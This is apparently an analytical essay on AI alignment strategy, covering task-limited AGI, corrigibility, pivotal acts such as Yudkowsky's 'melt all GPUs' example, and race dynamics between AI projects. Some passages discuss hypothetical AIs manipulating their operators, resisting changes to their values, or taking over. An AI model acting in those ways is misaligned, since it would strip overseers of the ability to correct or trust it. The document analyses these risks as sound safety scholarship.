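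### Two identical strawberries

Yudkowsky later used a harder strawberry task to show how much these limits have to achieve. The system has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells but not their molecules, on a plate and do nothing else important.

Gardeners can grow strawberries with the same genes, but not with the same arrangement of cells, which probably number in the tens of millions. The system would have to either build the fruit almost cell by cell or control its growth far better than any biologist can. It would presumably have to invent new technology, test it and correct its mistakes. But nobody has to tell it what a good future looks like, so the task separates the problem of directing a very capable system from the problem of choosing humanity's goals.

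The same difficulties are more serious here. The makers have to define "identical" for cells that keep changing, and make sure the system copies the strawberry instead of faking the microscope images. Equipment that can assemble living tissue might also assemble a new disease, so a low-impact plan has to deal with the equipment afterwards. Once the system is almost certain that the strawberries match, it should stop rather than take over a power station to keep checking. An operator who changes her mind halfway through has to be able to halt every machine involved.

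Keeping the system's capability to a minimum helps much less with the strawberry task than with painting cars, because even the minimum the task requires is very high. The strawberries are useless in themselves, but the task is meant to be about as demanding as the jobs that could end the acute risk period. Makers who couldn't trust their system with strawberries shouldn't trust it with those jobs.

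### Whether a large task brings the danger back

The strawberry task suggests the main objection to limited AI. If any job large enough to matter requires general intelligence, the makers of a limited system still have to build something as dangerous as a sovereign. Arbital's *Pivotal act* concedes much of this. It says that it is easy to make an AI that is completely safe but can't change humanity's situation, and gives as examples Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Most interesting achievements need general cognitive abilities, and many interesting goals are hard to pursue safely without a detailed account of human values. The question for supporters of limited AI is therefore whether any task is both important enough to be worth doing and narrow enough to make the system much safer.

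Yudkowsky replied that limiting an AGI to a task could remove part of the problem even if it left the rest. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of getting a powerful system to pursue any chosen aim reliably. If it then has a 5% chance of describing human values well enough for a sovereign, its overall chance of success is 1%. If it has a 50% chance of describing a single task well enough, its overall chance is 10%, which is much better but still a terrible gamble. But if human values were almost as easy to describe as a task, nearly all the difficulty would lie in the first step, and limiting the system to a task would help very little. In an exchange with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky put the chance that a sovereign is much harder to build than a task-limited AGI at over 50%, but he kept some probability on it being only 1% harder.

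Christiano doubted that having people give the orders added much safety. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a genie that works safely with human involvement, then a modified version that usually acts on its prediction of what its user would say and only occasionally consults the user. The modified version should be about as safe as the original if its predictions are good enough. Christiano expected slightly wrong predictions to cause mostly ordinary mistakes, because a system doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user wouldn't order his own death.

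He also thought the original genie would be at a severe disadvantage because people would have to take part in every significant decision. To make those decisions well, they might need advice from other AIs, and people would have to make decisions for those AIs too. If each decision led to three more, five levels of advice would require 243 decisions at the last level alone.

Yudkowsky agreed that the modified version would work if its predictions were accurate in every important case, but he didn't expect the systems people ought to build to predict humans that well. In his example, a user has about a 1% chance of making an important remark in each round of instructions. A system that always predicts silence will be right 99% of the time, but the remark will never come up, whereas a real user would have about a 63% chance of making it at least once in a hundred rounds. Yudkowsky thought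 getting a cautious system to make a burrito might be much easier than getting one to predict everything people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making.

Part of this disagreement was about how much damage a single error could do. Yudkowsky compared alignment to building a space shuttle, in which one faulty seal can destroy the vehicle. Christiano expected most errors to be regrettable but recoverable. If so, a system can learn much of what the proposed limits are meant to achieve. He preferred to see how far learning would go before designing each limit separately. If Yudkowsky is right, the limits are necessary, but they may also fail in ways that nobody notices in time.

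Others have since questioned whether a very capable system has to resemble a sovereign. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued against treating superintelligence as a single rational agent with its own goals. He instead described a range of AI services, which is closer to Karnofsky's tools. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to a recent book by Yudkowsky and Soares, takes their worry about alien motives seriously. It finds the worry less alarming for systems of intermediate ability, because people don't need to give such systems long-term goals that would still be good if pursued extremely hard. This argument is reasonable for systems that help with research under supervision, but it is less reassuring for the strawberry task, which probably requires a system to pursue a difficult goal through a long series of obstacles.

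### Corrigibility as the only goal

The earlier designs usually gave a system some other goal, such as painting cars, and then tried to stop that goal from interfering with correction. In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, tried to avoid this weakness in *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, which proposed making corrigibility the system's only goal. The system would fetch a strawberry because its operators asked for one, and its underlying aim would be to keep them able to understand it, correct it and shut it down.

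If this works, small mistakes in training should be less dangerous. A system with slightly wrong values has a reason to stop its makers from changing them, but one with slightly flawed corrigibility may still want its makers to find its faults and could help them do so. This depends on the system being close enough to corrigible in the right ways. A system that cared about obeying orders but not about telling its operators the truth might follow every instruction and never reveal the fault.

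In 2025, Harms described serious flaws in the proposal, including in his first attempt at a mathematical definition. He still thought corrigibility was the best available target for an AGI, but thought it would be wiser not to build one until people were much better at alignment.

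## Pivotal acts and the example of melting all GPUs

Limiting an AGI to one task only helps if some task could end the acute risk period. Yudkowsky called such a task a "pivotal act", and from 2021 his usual example was destroying every GPU (graphics processing unit, a chip used to train AI) in the world. He used the example to show roughly how powerful a system would have to be, and why he thought a weak and safe one would never be enough. He wasn't proposing that anyone destroy the GPUs.

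### Why the definition is strict

Arbital defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, an act qualifies if it settles the outcome in humanity's favour or makes a good outcome drastically more likely. The billion-year horizon excludes achievements that matter a great deal now but barely change the long-run odds.

Yudkowsky asked people not to stretch the term, because he expected them to be tempted. Suppose a funder worried about extinction starts offering grants for AI safety. A researcher applies with a paper she knows she can finish, about robotic vehicles putting truck drivers out of work. If someone objects that this has little to do with extinction, she can reply that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Even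 if every link is true, the drivers' jobs are one of a huge number of influences on how countries get along, so the paper barely changes the odds. Yudkowsky thought many strained arguments for a project's importance included a step like this, where the project slightly affects something that many other things also affect.

Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes, and the first item on Arbital's list of pivotal events was an unaligned AI taking over the universe. Rob Bensinger of MIRI complained that this left people without a short name for the good events. Anyone who asked for the easiest pivotal act was technically asking for the easiest way to save or destroy the world, and he thought destroying it was much easier. He changed the page on 16 November with Yudkowsky's agreement, but in older texts a "pivotal event" may be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's first published dialogue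 about the GPU example had appeared on 15 November, according to *Pivotal Acts*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject.

The deck-of-cards comparison, in which a red ace is a good superintelligence, helps show what Yudkowsky counted as pivotal. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the dealing continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. A joker that keeps every ace out of play forever would be enormously significant but not necessarily good, since it would also prevent anyone from drawing a red ace.

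Arbital's examples follow the same line:

| Verdict | Examples |
|---|---|
| Potentially pivotal | Enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest people without it; uploading people and running them at speeds closer to an AI's; preventing all hostile superintelligences, perhaps only temporarily |
| Borderline | A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies; a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 |
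| Not pivotal | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics; making a billion dollars on the stock market; a very expensive treatment that adds 5 IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very clever |

The strict line excludes small improvements that can add up. Twenty cards that each add one percentage point would raise the chance of a red ace from 50% to 70%, and a funder who could buy them cheaply should do so. Yudkowsky accepted that the category would be unnecessary if people could calculate how much each project improved the odds. But he doubted they could, and he expected that without a strict category, the money would go to ordinary research that universities would do anyway.

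### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Yudkowsky's most detailed candidate for a pivotal act starts with a behaviorist genie, an AI that knows little about human minds but is extremely good at engineering. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them on fast computers, and it finds a way to build one without simulating whole brains to test it. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

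Each researcher gets 10,000 days, or about 27 years, of thinking per calendar day, so the fifty together get nearly 1,400 researcher-years. If their project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, each of them has about 5,000 years to work on alignment before the rival catches up.

The fifty people might still fail, so uploading them doesn't save the world by itself. Yudkowsky counted it as pivotal because it changes what success depends on. Without it, the same people would be racing at the same speed as everyone else, with little time to check their work. Once uploaded, they would also be the only uploads in the world, so their contribution would not be lost among many similar ones.

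The extra speed is most useful for problems that people can solve by thinking. The researchers would have to wait 27 years for an experiment that takes a day in an ordinary laboratory. Outside review would also be very difficult, since someone reading at normal speed might need decades to check what one researcher wrote in a day. That is a serious problem if Wei Dai is right that a small team can't reliably find its own mistakes.

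In a later discussion, another participant suggested using thousands of very fast uploads to watch AGI projects around the world and intervene only when one was becoming dangerous. This would destroy much less property than attacking chips everywhere. But the uploads would have to keep policing the world for as long as anyone might build a dangerous system, a much bigger commitment than solving a research problem.

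### What "melt all GPUs" means

Yudkowsky set out the GPU example in September 2021, in an online dialogue with Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked on AI governance. He assumed that, even if many other things went well, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a few projects had AGI. After that, too many people would have code that could destroy the world if run with enough computing power. The first projects would have to use that period to prevent this.

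In the example, a project's AGI designs tiny self-copying machines that spread through the open air and destroy only GPUs. Yudkowsky later added that the machines would have to prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. AGI development would then stay suspended until someone chose to restart it. The name "melt all GPUs" is therefore slightly misleading, because the machines would be a permanent system of enforcement.

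Chips are the target because they are the part of AI development that a project could remove. Researchers keep publishing better algorithms, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public. But training a large neural network takes a large number of chips working together, and people can't copy chips the way they copy code.

Readers disagreed about whether a temporary stop would be enough. One suggested destroying every chip factory, and another replied that people would rebuild them within a generation and face the same problem again. The first reader answered that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, an extra ten years would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. Both have a point, because the value of a delay depends on what people do with it. A ten-year delay is pivotal if someone has a plan that will work and needs six years,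 but it probably isn't if nobody has a plan.

### Why Yudkowsky chose an act he did not recommend

Yudkowsky called the example a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act needs. Machines that work in the open must handle an enormous number of details, including people, wildlife and vital equipment, so this act would be unnecessarily hard to align. He said he had an easier act in mind but did not describe it.

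He openly explained why he used the example of melting GPUs. Every pivotal act he knew of was far outside what was politically acceptable, and he expected that to remain true. If he named the act he actually favoured, people would be outraged and the conversation would be about that. If he talked about GPUs, he could honestly tell anyone who was shocked that he didn't plan to do it.

This was convenient in conversation but makes his argument harder to assess. If melting all GPUs takes a more powerful system than a pivotal act requires, the dangers of that system are only an upper limit on the dangers a project has to accept. A system just powerful enough might be only slightly safer, or it might be much safer. Readers can't tell which without knowing the easier act. One reader asked whether that act had similar political problems and how Yudkowsky meant to tell the people who might need it.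 These seem like reasonable questions about a plan the world might depend on.

Other readers doubted that the example would work even as described. Ordinary processors can do some of the same calculations as GPUs, more slowly. Chip designers could also study how the machines recognize a GPU and design a chip they would miss. A defender replied that a project this capable could respond with further measures. That is probably true, but each measure makes the task larger and gives the system more decisions to get right.

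Another reader wondered why the machines should be much harder to control than self-driving cars, since the machines could follow simple rules, take materials only from approved places and accept remote commands. The reply was that the hard part is aligning the AGI that designs them. The reader then suggested checking the designs in simulations and sealed environments, and giving the AGI little information about the world beyond physics and chemistry. This might reduce the danger considerably, but it relies on people recognizing harmful features in designs they couldn't have produced themselves.

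One participant expected the nearest government to arrest the team and seize its AGI as soon as the GPUs began to melt. Yudkowsky agreed that he didn't see how the world could realistically reach the position his example assumed, even if someone solved alignment. He didn't expect the owners of the big AI companies, or their local governments, to knowingly go along with a pivotal act. But he found it much easier to imagine Demis Hassabis of DeepMind forming a secret team, or making an emergency pact with Singapore, than to see how anyone would safely align the AGI. The participant doubted that a small country could keep the AGI from larger countries whose property had just been destroyed. Yudkowsky had no solution to this political problem.

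### Whether a weak system could do it

In 2022, Yudkowsky claimed that there are no "pivotal weak acts". A weak act, in this sense, is one that a system could perform while being too limited to be dangerous, but that would still stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. If people could stop all the other projects without advanced AI, they could do it now. They can't, because the other projects don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are.
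2. They therefore need a system that can do things they couldn't have worked out themselves.
3. A system that can do this against the opposition of much of the world is too capable to be safe merely because it is weak.

He didn't conclude that every such system must be deadly, but he compared one to a nuclear reactor, which needs a design that actively keeps it from melting down. He set a low bar for safety, saying he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

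The third step is the weakest. A calculator does arithmetic that no human can match, and it isn't dangerous. A narrow system may be far better than people at one thing without being able to do much else, so the dispute is about whether any narrow skill would be enough for a pivotal act, and people have proposed several.

**Proving theorems.** Ngo thought an AI might become far better than humans at mathematics without having goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was plausible, and said that if a machine-checked proof of some theorem would save the world, he would want everyone to work on that immediately. But nobody had found such a theorem. Arbital likewise argues that a system that can output only proofs of theorems its makers chose in advance might greatly advance mathematics but would not remove the danger from AI.

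Ngo mainly suggested having AI systems solve alignment before any of them became good at seeking power. He pointed out that evolution had shaped humans to compete for power but had hardly shaped them for science, whereas developers can train an AI mostly on science. Yudkowsky thought alignment research was among the more dangerous tasks to give an AI, because the system would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He preferred to have a system think about engineering and as little as possible about anything else. Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will use its answer. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines would kill its operators if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to do it.

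Yudkowsky argued that a system that only writes plans could still be dangerous, even though people can refuse to follow them, because the danger comes from how hard the plan was to find. A program that prints "go and save the world" is perfectly safe, but anyone could have written that plan. To find a plan good enough to succeed where people have failed, a system must search through a great many ways of affecting the world, which could include ways of influencing the people who read the plan. Ngo thought one could still train a system to give only short, general plans, which would leave less room for manipulation. This would help if a short plan were enough, but people might need the details it left out.

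Ngo also suggested using AI to monitor all AGI projects, or to give world leaders compelling reasons to restrict them. Yudkowsky thought effective monitoring was politically unrealistic, and that weaker monitoring would fail once knowledge had spread. To persuade unwilling leaders, an AI would need superhuman skill at manipulating people, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align.

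DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without knowing about human affairs. If designing advanced nanotechnology were a similar problem, a similarly narrow system might do it safely. Yudkowsky called this one of the more plausible miracles, but he expected the work to require new concepts and reasoning across unfamiliar subjects. He found it hard to believe that a system could do this using trillions of shallow thoughts, without ever recognizing that humans exist.

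None of these is a clear counterexample, because nobody has shown that any of them would stop every dangerous project. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule them out either. Language models have since become much better at science and mathematics than the ones he and Ngo discussed, and the dispute continues. Yudkowsky can call a capable new system too weak if it hasn't ended the danger, or too strong if it turns out to be dangerous. The claim would be easier to test if he had said in advance which abilities he expected to appear together.

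His first step also assumes that if people can't do something now, doing it will take a powerful AI. In some cases, more time might be enough. Arbital's list of candidates includes large improvements in human intelligence, which people might achieve over several generations without AGI. A modest AI might also make an agreement between governments easier to verify, or a frightening accident might make governments want such an agreement. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore much easier to defend if it means that no weak act will be available in time.

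### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In a second dialogue, which Soares also moderated, Ngo used nuclear weapons to argue that Yudkowsky underestimated politics. He imagined Yudkowsky in the 1930s predicting that, thirty years after the first bombs, anyone would be able to build one in a back yard and governments would be too incompetent to prevent it. Ngo admitted he wouldn't have had a good answer then. But governments did much better, partly because the details of enriching uranium gave them something to control. Ngo hoped the details of AI development would do the same, and thought limits on computing power were already a promising example.

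Yudkowsky agreed that the nuclear case had gone surprisingly well, but he saw several reasons why AI would be harder. Many countries have no uranium to mine, centrifuges were difficult to build, and no country gains by starting a nuclear war. He thought AI would be more like a bomb that produced more wealth the larger it was made, until at some unknown size it set fire to the atmosphere. Ngo pointed out that nuclear power does produce wealth. Yudkowsky compared power stations to narrow AI, because running more of them is profitable, but turning one up to a level that might destroy the world doesn't bring in ever more money.

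Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, distinguished between treaties that governments cared about and treaties they didn't. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties provided for inspections, and he thought these had worked. The biological weapons treaty did not, because the great powers weren't very interested in such weapons. He thought the equivalent for AI would be for countries to agree on a fine statement of safety principles and then all build AGI dangerously anyway. Yudkowsky found this extremely plausible.

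Soares thought Ngo and Yudkowsky had two main disagreements. One was whether AI would develop the general reasoning that makes it dangerous before people had used systems without that reasoning to end the danger. The other was how easily politics or fairly safe AI could end the danger. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky about how intelligence works and still think he is too pessimistic about governments.

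### Whether the concept favours heroic actions

In June 2022 Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, wrote a post asking people to keep to the strict definition of "pivotal act". He had seen people use the term for anything that might delay AGI by a few years or decades. When he asked some of them what they would do with the extra time, they seemed surprised to realize they also needed a plan for that.

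One critic replied that people would do better to drop the term "pivotal act", because it creates an artificial gap between pivotal acts and all other actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. He challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. He expected AI safety to work like safety at a nuclear power station, where a brave team of firefighters might prevent a disaster one day, but most of the safety comes from many layers of protection that stop small failures from spreading. Incentives, better tools and many separate improvements might gradually turn the world towards a good outcome, without any event that people recognized as decisive at the time.

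A defender of the concept answered that AGI is new, so the absence of past examples proves little. He argued that people who rely on a general rule that heroic actions rarely matter will have no warning of an exception. He also thought that people who talk only about gradual improvement can avoid difficult choices, because they never have to describe how the danger ends. The critic responded that he had never said heroic actions couldn't matter, only that most safety comes from other things.

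Raemon accepted part of the criticism. He thought people who disliked the concept should stop using it rather than weaken it, but would still have to explain how their efforts would together end the acute risk period. This requirement seems the most useful part of the strict definition, and a gradual plan can meet it too. If ten measures each halve the remaining annual risk, together they reduce it by a factor of about a thousand, although none is pivotal alone. But if each measure stops only the most careful projects, all ten may have no effect on the reckless ones.

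Some readers objected to how Yudkowsky had tried to protect the term. One complained that the page called stretching it discourteous, as though there were a rule of manners against it, and attributed the usage to "AI alignment researchers" when that might mean half a dozen people at MIRI. Another suggested that a duller name, such as "gigayear benefit", would have needed less protection. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected on more practical grounds that a team intending to shut down everyone else's projects by force would probably struggle.

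### Pressure inside the winning project

Both sides usually assume that a project has plenty of time once it has stopped all its rivals. Thomas Cederborg challenged this in October 2024. He imagined a limited AI that shuts down every competing project, uploads a team of designers, keeps them sane and ensures that they hit whatever alignment target they aim at. An alignment target is what a future sovereign AI is supposed to pursue, such as coherent extrapolated volition. He argued that even with such an AI, pressure inside the project might force the designers to choose a target quickly.

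In one of Cederborg's examples, the United Nations Security Council authorizes the limited AI, and voters around the world choose the target. All but one of the proposed targets would work out well. The exception adds up everyone's wishes after putting them on a common scale, and it has a flaw that nobody has noticed. A sovereign AI with this target would give people long and pleasant lives while gradually persuading them to have fewer descendants, and humanity would disappear after a few dozen generations. The designers add a final check by a simulated judge, but the judge is too anxious to object to anything. Unless someone spots the flaw before the vote, voters may choose this target.

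Cederborg concluded that people should start studying possible targets now instead of waiting until after a pivotal act. A commenter objected that an act which doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal by definition. Another pointed out that Arbital counts the uploading example as pivotal even though the researchers may fail. Cederborg changed his title anyway, because he hadn't meant to imply that launching the limited AI was necessarily a good thing.

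How much his argument matters depends on where the pressure comes from. If politicians or the public want a decision within a month, uploaded researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed still have over 800 years each. If the pressure comes from the researchers themselves, the extra speed doesn't help. If their group has a 1% chance of breaking down in each year its members experience, it has about a 24% chance of breaking down on the first calendar day and about 85% within a week. A project could slow or pause the uploads, but it would lose some of the time the uploads were supposed to provide.

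### What the example would have to destroy today

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, data-centre GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Companies have installed many more chips since then. The estimate also includes chips that aren't GPUs, such as the ones Google designs for its own models, so melting only the GPUs would mainly have given Google an enormous lead.

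Destroying most of the chips would not be enough. If 1% of that computing power survived, it would equal 150,000 H100s. A project that needed 100,000 H100s to train a dangerous AGI could still do so if it collected the surviving chips in one place. Destroying 99.9% would leave the equivalent of only 15,000. Hundreds of millions of personal computers and game consoles also contain graphics processors, although these are slower and much harder to combine.

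A participant in the 2021 discussion said that destroying every computer would stop AI for a very long time but wreck the economy, and that destroying fewer would reduce both the delay and the damage. The damage would be greater now than in 2021, because many more businesses depend on AI chips. New chips may be easier to control than existing ones, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Yudkowsky accepted that a narrow supply chain might make such control more feasible.

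Any limit on chips would also have to become stricter as algorithms improved. Ngo cited an estimate by OpenAI that better algorithms had reduced the computing needed for a particular task 44-fold in seven years. At that rate, a dangerous AGI that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 2,300 after seven years, 52 after fourteen and one after about twenty-one. If efficiency tripled every year instead, it would need only one after ten or eleven years. Research would probably slow without large numbers of chips for experiments, so the limit might last longer.

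Yudkowsky expected entirely new algorithms to matter more than improvements to existing ones. He thought governments would have to control individual GPUs after another change as large as the rise of deep learning. He wouldn't have been surprised if people could run something close to an AGI on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of work.

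## The argument for being first

A careful project can carry out a pivotal act only if it builds an aligned AGI before a careless project builds an unaligned one. People who accepted the reasoning so far therefore had reason to join the race, or to help someone in it, even if they thought the race was dangerous.

Suppose several projects are running, nobody can stop them, and the first to finish will decide the outcome. Whichever of them finishes first, the risk of catastrophe is 50%. Another group has thought much harder about safety, and its system would carry a 10% risk. If the group stays out on principle, the risk remains 50%. If it joins and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the risk falls to about 37%. The technology arrives either way, so by staying out, the group leaves its design to people who care less about safety.

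In "Stuck In Throat", a post from November 2008, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's argument as he understood it. If nobody can prevent all other attempts to build such an AI, the only reasonable strategy is to try to be first with one whose aims its makers know and have chosen well. Hanson agreed with that, but he found it hard to believe the premise that an AI's ability might double in something like an hour, so that it would be far ahead before any other team could react.

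The calculation also assumes that the risks stay the same when the careful group joins. If another competitor makes everyone hurry, each careless project might carry a 60% risk and the careful one 30%. The overall risk is then 50% again, so the group has not lowered it by joining.

### Build, help or get well ahead

People have drawn at least three plans from this argument, and each needs something different to be true.

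The Singularity Institute originally meant to build the AI itself. That plan makes sense only if a group has a real chance of finishing first and is as careful as it believes. In the example, a group with a 1% chance of winning would lower the risk from 50% to 49.6%. It could easily cancel that benefit by making its rivals hurry slightly.

Another plan, which MIRI later hoped to follow, is to help whichever project is most careful. This adds no new competitor, but the helpers have to know which project that is. Outsiders could hardly apply Yudkowsky's own test for a project's attitude to alignment. A project may also become less careful after the helpers have made it faster.

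The most demanding plan is to get far enough ahead to have time for safety work before rivals catch up. A project one week ahead has one week for extra tests, while a project two years ahead can spend eighteen months on them and still finish first. Yudkowsky's requirement of a two-year lead is an example of this plan. A project following it may be tempted to neglect safety for years to build its lead, then find that the neglected work takes longer than the lead allows.

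### Whether expecting one winner creates enemies

If rivals hear the argument and conclude that they are fighting for everything, they might hurry. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this over two days in November 2008.

Yudkowsky imagined a state that is one day ahead of others in running uploaded human researchers on computer chips. Within an hour, the uploads might be thinking 100,000 times as fast as a human, and an hour later, a million times as fast. The state could publish its methods and let everyone join in, but it would have to trust that no partner was hiding a trick that made that partner's researchers ten times faster.

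Hanson replied in a post called "Total Tech Wars". All new technologies have winners and losers, he wrote, so people can describe any of them as a war, and any conflict as a total war, in which surrender is unacceptable and cooperation makes no sense. He thought total wars were self-fulfilling, because one exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. If a group with a breakthrough saw itself in a total war, it might turn all its gains into military power, and others who expected this might have to do the same. He wanted people to avoid discussing the possibility in ways that others could reasonably take as a threat. He also warned that governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races after overestimating the advantage of being first.

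Yudkowsky answered the next day in "Singletons Rule OK", and in comments on both posts. He disliked the phrase "total tech war" and preferred "winner-take-all", by which he meant a technology that tends to give one local group the option of becoming a singleton. Whether the group takes that option, or hurts anyone, is a separate matter. He described three possibilities:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody comes to dominate, even if participants keep their discoveries to themselves.
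- Progress is somewhat steep. One participant pulls ahead if they all keep secrets, but nobody can dominate if they share.
- Progress has sudden cliffs, or is naturally hard to share. Even if participants share everything up to a certain date, one of them can make one more discovery and take over the world.

He argued that expectations can fulfil themselves only when progress is somewhat steep. He thought nanotechnology was probably like that, but that AI had cliffs, so people would face a winner-take-all contest whatever they said about it. He also said he had designed coherent extrapolated volition partly to reduce conflict. Projects that all plan to follow humanity's considered wishes have less to fight over than two projects that want to impose libertarianism and social democracy respectively.

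Hanson was unconvinced. He said it makes little difference to the losers whether the winner shoots them or starves them. He wanted a very good argument that AI would be far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, and he had not yet seen one. When Yudkowsky asked what he would do if he came to believe it, Hanson said that in a total war he would fight, though he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition.

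In the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*, Hanson explained that he was expressing "mild horror at encouraging total war" and had expected others to share it. Carl Shulman replied that others did share it, but that accurate discussion also had benefits. Yudkowsky compared Hanson to a libertarian who overhears socialists talking and accuses them of wanting babies to starve. The socialists never mentioned babies, and the accusation makes sense only to someone who already accepts the libertarian's economics.

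Hanson's best point was that even if Yudkowsky is wrong and new AIs can't easily take over the world, a project that announces a plan to do so may provoke a serious conflict, because its rivals will act on what they believe. Hostility could also matter if Yudkowsky is right and AI progress has a cliff, because the projects still have to decide how much care to take on the way to it.

### A model of the race

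Five years later, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examined how hostility affects those decisions by modelling a race in which teams can gain speed by giving up safety.

Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum. The team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

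A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, capped at 1.

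If one team leads another by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would make winning worth just under 0.2 to it. If it stays behind, the leader has a 40% chance of success, and the second team values that success at 0.5, so losing is worth 0.2. It therefore has no reason to overtake. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level of just under 0.4. That would be better than the 0.3 it could expect from losing, so it would cut its precautions and win.

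With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can be completely safe and there is no disaster. If the lead stays at 0.2 but the enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged over all the leads that chance might produce. The table uses their formulas for a race in which capability ranges from 0 to 2, so capability can affect a team's score twice as much as precautions can.

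| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely in every column. So does having more teams, because the leader's lead is then usually smaller.

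More surprisingly, information can make teams less careful. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead, whereas teams that know nothing can't tell whether they are in that position. Armstrong and colleagues thought the real situation was close to the case in which teams don't even know their own capability. Organizations know what staff and equipment they have, but they don't know how hard AI is to build or which approach will work.

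Some of these results have exceptions. If capability ranges only from 0 to 0.5, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 78% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, but 67% when each also knows the other's. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. If capability ranges from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

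In the model, a team's good intentions may not count for much. All the teams have the same reasons to want safety, and the winner's caution depends on its lead and on the enmity between teams. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1 and 0.5, with enmity of 0.5. The leader is completely safe. If a well-meaning third team joins with a capability of 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 80%. If the newcomer's capability is 1.1, it wins, but the chance of disaster is still 80%. It can join harmlessly if its capability is at least 1.5 or if it works with the leader. Armstrong and colleagues therefore thought that merging teams was the most useful way to reduce their number.

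The model leaves out the rival that most worries supporters of racing, a team that sees no danger and takes no precautions whatever anyone else does. Against such a team, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can't raise its safety level above about 0.2 and still win. The resulting 80% chance of disaster is terrible, but if the leader steps aside, disaster is certain in the model. So the argument for being first is stronger when rivals can't be persuaded that there is a danger than when they cut corners for fear of losing.

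The model also assumes that a team can be completely safe if it is willing to be slow. If the best available methods fail a third of the time, no lead will reduce the risk below one in three unless the team uses the time to find better methods.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a promise that would have removed a competitor in much this way. It said it was concerned that the late stages of AGI development might become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

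The charter combined this promise with a plan to try to build safe AGI directly, though OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build it. OpenAI thought it had to be at the cutting edge because advocating good policies would not be enough.

Such a promise would be most useful just before the end of a race, when a close second team does the most damage. But OpenAI would have to decide whether its rival shared its values, cared enough about safety and was likely to succeed. A company in a race has strong reasons to answer no. Two companies with the same clause might each conclude that the other should be the one to help. The promise also doesn't cover a reckless project that is close to AGI, so OpenAI could keep racing against it.

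It is doubtful that the promise still means much. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles that do not mention stepping aside. Euronews (2026) reported on that basis that OpenAI would no longer do so. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June with the clause intact. But in its public policy agenda, published that same month, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles.

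The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* quotes the passage closest to the old promise. In it, OpenAI expects periods in which it will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could lead to more cooperation than the original clause, which applied only near the end of a race. But the new passage has no trigger, and OpenAI does not promise to stop competing.

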